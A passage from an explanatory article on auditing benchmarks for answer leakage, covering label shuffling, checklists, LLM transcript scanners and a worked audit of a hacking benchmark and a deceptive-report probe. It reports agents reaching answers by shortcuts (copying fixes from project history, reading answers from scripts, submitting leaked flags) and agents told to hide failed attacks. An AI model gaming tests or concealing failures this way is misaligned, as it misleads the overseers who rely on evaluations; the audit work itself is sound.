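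Across seven tasks, the program produced 348 hits, and the human readers found no real leaks among them. For instance, it flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they made up. Srivastava and colleagues had deliberately tuned the program to flag too much, so false alarms were expected. But the number of false alarms doesn't show how many real leaks the program would find. An auditor can measure that by planting a few known leaks, such as a copy of the answer file, and checking whether the program reports them.

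### Info sheets and checklists

A written form can make builders answer these questions up front. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions that requires researchers to argue that their results are free of leakage. On their project page, they say that info sheets would have exposed the leak in each of the civil war studies. They already knew where the errors were, so this is weaker evidence than a trial in which reviewers used the sheets on unfamiliar papers would be.

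Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that reviewers cannot verify the answers unless they can rerun the analysis, and that a wrong answer may give reviewers false assurance. They add that subtle leaks can get past authors and reviewers who know little about machine learning.

*REFORMS* (2023) is a broader checklist of 32 items for scientific studies that use machine learning. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on the items, but a checklist is "far from enough" to fix the field's problems. A benchmark for agents needs further questions about tools, files and graders. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 10 criteria for whether an agent needs the intended ability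 to succeed and 20 for whether the score reflects real success.

The evidence that checklists help comes from other kinds of research. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compares 80 animal studies published in *Nature* and *Cell* in 2013, before *Nature* introduced a mandatory checklist, and in 2015, after it did. *Cell* did not introduce one. Reporting of randomization, blinding and sample-size estimates improved at least three times as much in *Nature* as in *Cell*. The study measured reporting, not whether researchers made fewer errors, and none of the items concerned leakage.

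A completed form can still contain wrong answers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* found that trained assessors agreed poorly on some checklist items, and on one technical question they agreed no more often than by chance. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported in published papers?*, which concerns clinical trials, suggests that editors or reviewers should check at least the core items. For a safety benchmark, a second person could answer the same questions from the code without seeing the builder's answers, then compare the two sets.

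### Shuffling the labels

Suppose a study has 1,000 patient records, half of them labeled positive. An auditor shuffles the labels at random, so that they have nothing to do with the patients, and reruns the whole pipeline from the raw data, including filling in missing values, choosing the inputs, training and scoring. A sound pipeline should now have an AUROC of about 0.5. If it averages 0.7 over several shuffles, some step is leaking the shuffled labels to the model.

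The auditor has to shuffle the labels before any processing. If a program has already computed an input from the true labels, that input will not match labels shuffled later, and the audit will miss the leak.

Shuffling the labels cannot detect a proxy that was in the data from the start. A prescription for lisinopril stays in the patient's record, but shuffling breaks its link to the label along with every legitimate link. The score therefore falls to chance whether or not the prescription was a leak.

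*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) shows both results. The paper describes an R package that fits models with safeguards against leakage and then audits them. Some of its simulations use random outcomes, which has the same effect as shuffling. In these simulations, a clean pipeline had an AUROC of about 0.50. An input made by adding a little noise to the outcome raised this to 0.99, and inputs that averaged the outcome over a patient or a laboratory batch raised it to about 0.72. An input containing a future biomarker value left the AUROC at chance, but it raised the AUROC by an average of 0.028 in simulations with a real signal.

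Researchers also use shuffling to test whether a model has learned anything, by comparing its real score with its shuffled scores. A model that uses a leak also passes this test. Korkmaz tried a quick version that compares shuffled labels with finished predictions, and it gave a positive result for 84.2% of clean datasets that contained a real signal. An auditor looking for leakage should instead compare the shuffled score with chance.

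Shuffling labels can hide a leak that processing creates. In the earlier simulation of cancer-microbe normalization, the fake diseases were detectable only when they were unevenly spread across the batches. A full shuffle spreads them evenly, which removes the condition that causes the leak. An auditor who knows about the batches can instead shuffle within each one, which preserves the imbalance, and compare the scores with and without normalization.

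Text written by a language model raises a similar difficulty. In *Note2Narr*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned university counsellors' notes on 224 students into 981 synthetic counselling dialogues. They then trained classifiers to predict each student's diagnosis and its severity from the dialogues. The best classifier had an average AUROC of 0.739 over 19 labels, compared with 0.509 over 200 runs with shuffled training labels.

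Shuffling the labels after the dialogues are written shows that the two are related, but not why. During generation, a supervising model compared each exchange with the student's psychological label and could rewrite the exchange. The dialogues may therefore reveal more about the label than a real conversation would, and this test cannot detect that. A full test would shuffle the labels first and then generate all the dialogues again. Generating them the first time took about 60 hours.

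### Removing or masking a suspected leak

Chen and colleagues also searched the dialogues for direct mentions of the label. For 14 of the 224 students, the true disorder and its severity appeared close together in the text, as in "moderate depression". For 47 students, the text contained a phrase such as "diagnosed with". They masked the names of disorders, the words for severity and the diagnostic phrases, then repeated the experiment. No classifier's average AUROC changed by more than 0.001, so the classifiers apparently did not depend on explicit diagnoses. But masking these words does not remove the supervising model's other edits, such as sleeplessness it may have added to make a dialogue fit a diagnosis of depression.

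An auditor should mask both classes in the same way and change only one thing at a time in the rerun. Korkmaz's case study shows why. The task was to predict three-year survival with ovarian cancer from gene activity in 2,015 samples. A careful pipeline had an AUROC of 0.610, and a careless one with three deliberately leaky inputs had 0.810. The two also differed in how they selected genes and split the data, so Korkmaz ran intermediate versions to separate the effects. The leaky inputs accounted for 0.093 of the 0.200 gap, gene selection for 0.072 and the split for 0.035. Making the changes in another order could give different shares, but it would still be wrong to attribute the whole gap to the leaky inputs.

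The case study also shows why an automatic search for suspicious inputs is not enough. The package flags an input if its association with the label reaches 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one planted leak, the outcome itself with noise added, scored only 0.540. A second scan, which considers all the inputs together, distinguished the leaky data from the clean data in the case study, but it also flagged clean data in simulations with a strong real signal.

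### Using models to read transcripts

Agent transcripts can be too long for people to read in full, so Mohl and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could read them instead. They gave each model instructions for spotting leaked answers, and separate instructions for spotting broken tools, tasks that are easy to guess, and unclear answer formats. The models, which they call scanners, grade each transcript from 0 to 3.

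| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a fault |
| 1 | Ambiguous signs |
| 2 | A clear fault that does not seem to affect the validity of the test |
| 3 | A clear fault that affects whether the agent passes |

A grade of 2 or 3 counts as a flag. The scanners checked 1,081 transcripts from five benchmarks for leaked answers, and people graded 333 of them. In the table, weighted kappa measures agreement on the four grades and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

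| Scanner for leaked answers | Share of leaks it flagged | Share of its flags that people confirmed | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 39% | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Flag if either model flags | 75% | 37% | 0.35 |

Together, the two models still missed a quarter of the leaks, and most of their flags were false alarms. The people who graded these transcripts could also see the scanners' output, which may have increased their agreement with the scanners. In an earlier set, graded without that help, GPT-5.4 found 53% of the leaks and Sonnet 47%. Mohl and colleagues had used that set to refine the instructions, so it is not an independent test either. An auditor would be wise to assume that a scanner finds about half of the leaks.

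With that assumption, one can work out how many transcripts to scan. If a share v of transcripts contains a leak and the reader notices a share d of leaks, then

chance of finding nothing in n transcripts = (1 − v × d)ⁿ

If 5% of transcripts contain a leak, the chance of finding none falls below 5% after 74 transcripts for a reader who notices 80% of leaks, and after 119 for one who notices half. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 75 transcripts for human readers and 120 for scanners. An auditor who checks that many and finds no leaks can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 20 transcripts contains one.

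The scanners did find real problems. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun the code behind published research. One task was to report the label of the orange line in a final plot, and the agent read it from the plotting script without running the analysis. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model found the official fix in the project's later history and copied it, including the programmers' comments.

Other flags came from misunderstandings. The scanners flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because the agents in that test are supposed to look for hidden information. GPT-5.4 also flagged ordinary messages from a simulated customer as leaks.

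Scanners can detect a leak only if an agent uses or comes across it. Mohl and colleagues suggest adding runs by agents instructed to look for shortcuts. This would be especially useful before testing a new model, which may search more thoroughly than the models in the old transcripts.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a server to find a flag and then write a report on what it did. The developer has promised to add safeguards if the model solves 40% of the tasks, and reports that the model solves 96, or 48%.

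The developer also has a probe for detecting deceptive reports and has collected one honest and one deceptive report for each task to test it. The probe scores the deceptive report higher in 188 of the 200 pairs, or 94%, where chance is 50%.

The claims to audit are that the hacking score shows what the model can do against a network nobody has written about, and that the probe works on agents nobody has told to lie.

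**Inputs.** In 26 tasks, the auditor finds the flag in a leftover setup file, and for another 34 the auditor finds a published walkthrough. The deceptive reports came from agents told to hide a failed attack. The developer deleted that instruction, but many of the reports still end with "as instructed".

**Label rule.** No rule computes either label from the input, because the flags are random strings and the label of a report depends on what the developer told the agent.

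**Baselines.** The agent still submits the right flag in 31 tasks when the target servers are switched off, which makes an honest solution impossible. A classifier that uses only word counts ranks 89% of the report pairs correctly.

To test for leakage, the auditor shuffles the labels by swapping them in a random half of the report pairs, then reruns the probe's whole pipeline. Over 20 such runs, the average score is 57% instead of the 50% expected by chance. This happens because the developer chose the best of the model's 60 layers by its score on all 200 pairs, including those used for testing. When the pipeline chooses the layer using only the training pairs, the shuffled average falls to 50% and the score with the real labels falls to 93% (186 of 200 pairs).

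The hacking tasks involve no training, so there are no training labels to shuffle. The auditor can run a similar test by giving every server a new random flag. An agent that copies an old flag will then fail, though one that has seen a walkthrough will still have an advantage.

**Rerun.** The auditor sets new flags, deletes the setup files, blocks the walkthroughs and runs all 200 tasks again.

| | Solved in the cleaned run | Failed in the cleaned run |
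|---|---|---|
| Solved in the original run | 66 | 30 |
| Failed in the original run | 6 | 98 |

The score falls from 96 tasks to 72, or from 48% to 36%, so the estimated inflation is 12 percentage points. Let b be the number of tasks solved only in the original run, c the number solved only in the cleaned run and n the number of tasks. Then

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

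With b = 30, c = 6 and n = 200, the standard error is √33.12/200, or 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 2.9, or about 6 to 18 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a wider interval of 2 to 22 points, because it would ignore that both runs used the same tasks.

Here n must be the number of independent units. Baygin and colleagues note that 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 units when the claim is about new people. If the auditor ran each of the 200 tasks five times, n would still be 200, and the auditor should first average the five results for each task.

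For the reports, the auditor gives both members of each pair the same neutral ending and runs the language model again to get new activations. The probe now ranks 160 pairs correctly, or 80%. It gets 30 pairs wrong that it had ranked correctly, and 4 right that it had ranked wrongly. Its accuracy falls by 13 points, with an interval of about 8 to 18 by the same formula. The word-count classifier's accuracy drops to 68%.

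The auditor reads the transcripts of all 72 successes from the cleaned run and finds no further leaks. If a reader has an 80% chance of noticing each leak, independently of the others, the chance of missing both of two leaks is 0.2², or 4%. But a reader who does not recognize one kind of leak will miss every instance of it.

The model solves 13 of 40 newly written tasks, or 33%, with a confidence interval of 18% to 47%. This result is consistent with the corrected score but is only weak evidence for it. The developer also runs the probe on ordinary agent reports, using a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest reports in the test, and it flags 6% of them. Either the agents lie more often than anyone thought or real reports differ from those in the test, and someone has to read a sample of the flagged reports to find out which.

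The corrected hacking score is 36%, with an interval of 29% to 43%. The original score of 48% overstated the model's ability, but the interval includes the 40% threshold, so the audit does not establish that the model is below it. The probe's corrected score is 80%, 12 points higher than the score from counting words, with an interval of 74% to 86%.

### Dropping items, computing time and publication

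Dropping the 60 leaky tasks would have taken less work than repairing them, but it would have changed the score. Suppose the model solved 46 of the other 140 tasks (33%) in the original run. That is lower than the 36% it scored on all 200 tasks after the repairs, because the leaky tasks were easier than the rest. With the leaks removed, the model solved 27 of those 60 tasks (45%) but only 45 of the other 140 (32%). If the leaky tasks had been harder than the rest, dropping them would have given a higher score than repairing them.

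An auditor who has to drop items should report how they differ in topic and difficulty from the remaining items. Dropping only the items on which a particular model cheated is worse, because each model is then scored on a different set of items.

Reruns can take a lot of compute. Korkmaz estimates that retraining the model for every shuffle, with 200 shuffles for each of 9,000 datasets, would have lengthened the main simulation from about 75 minutes to more than 100 hours. An auditor with one dataset can often begin with 20 shuffles, since a large processing leak should already show in the average. For agents, Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task, so even one repeat of the whole test may be unaffordable. In that case, rerunning a random sample of tasks is still better than not rerunning any, though the confidence interval will be wider.

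Publishing the results of an audit can make a leak worse. A list of tasks with the locations of their answers may end up in the training data of later models, or an agent may find it on the web. Such a hint can have a large effect, as the instruction to read the project's history did on SWE-Bench Pro. Mohl and colleagues released their transcripts so that others could check and extend the work, but these carry the same risk because the transcript of a successful run contains a solution.

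If a leak is kept secret, other developers will go on using the faulty test and comparing their models with inflated scores. The civil war data spread to later papers this way. A reasonable compromise is to repair the benchmark first, then publish the cleaned version with the kind of leak, the number of affected items and the corrected scores. The builder can share the list of affected items privately with people who need to reinterpret old results. If the answers are already public and can't be changed, as with a walkthrough of a fixed exercise, the builder should replace those items.
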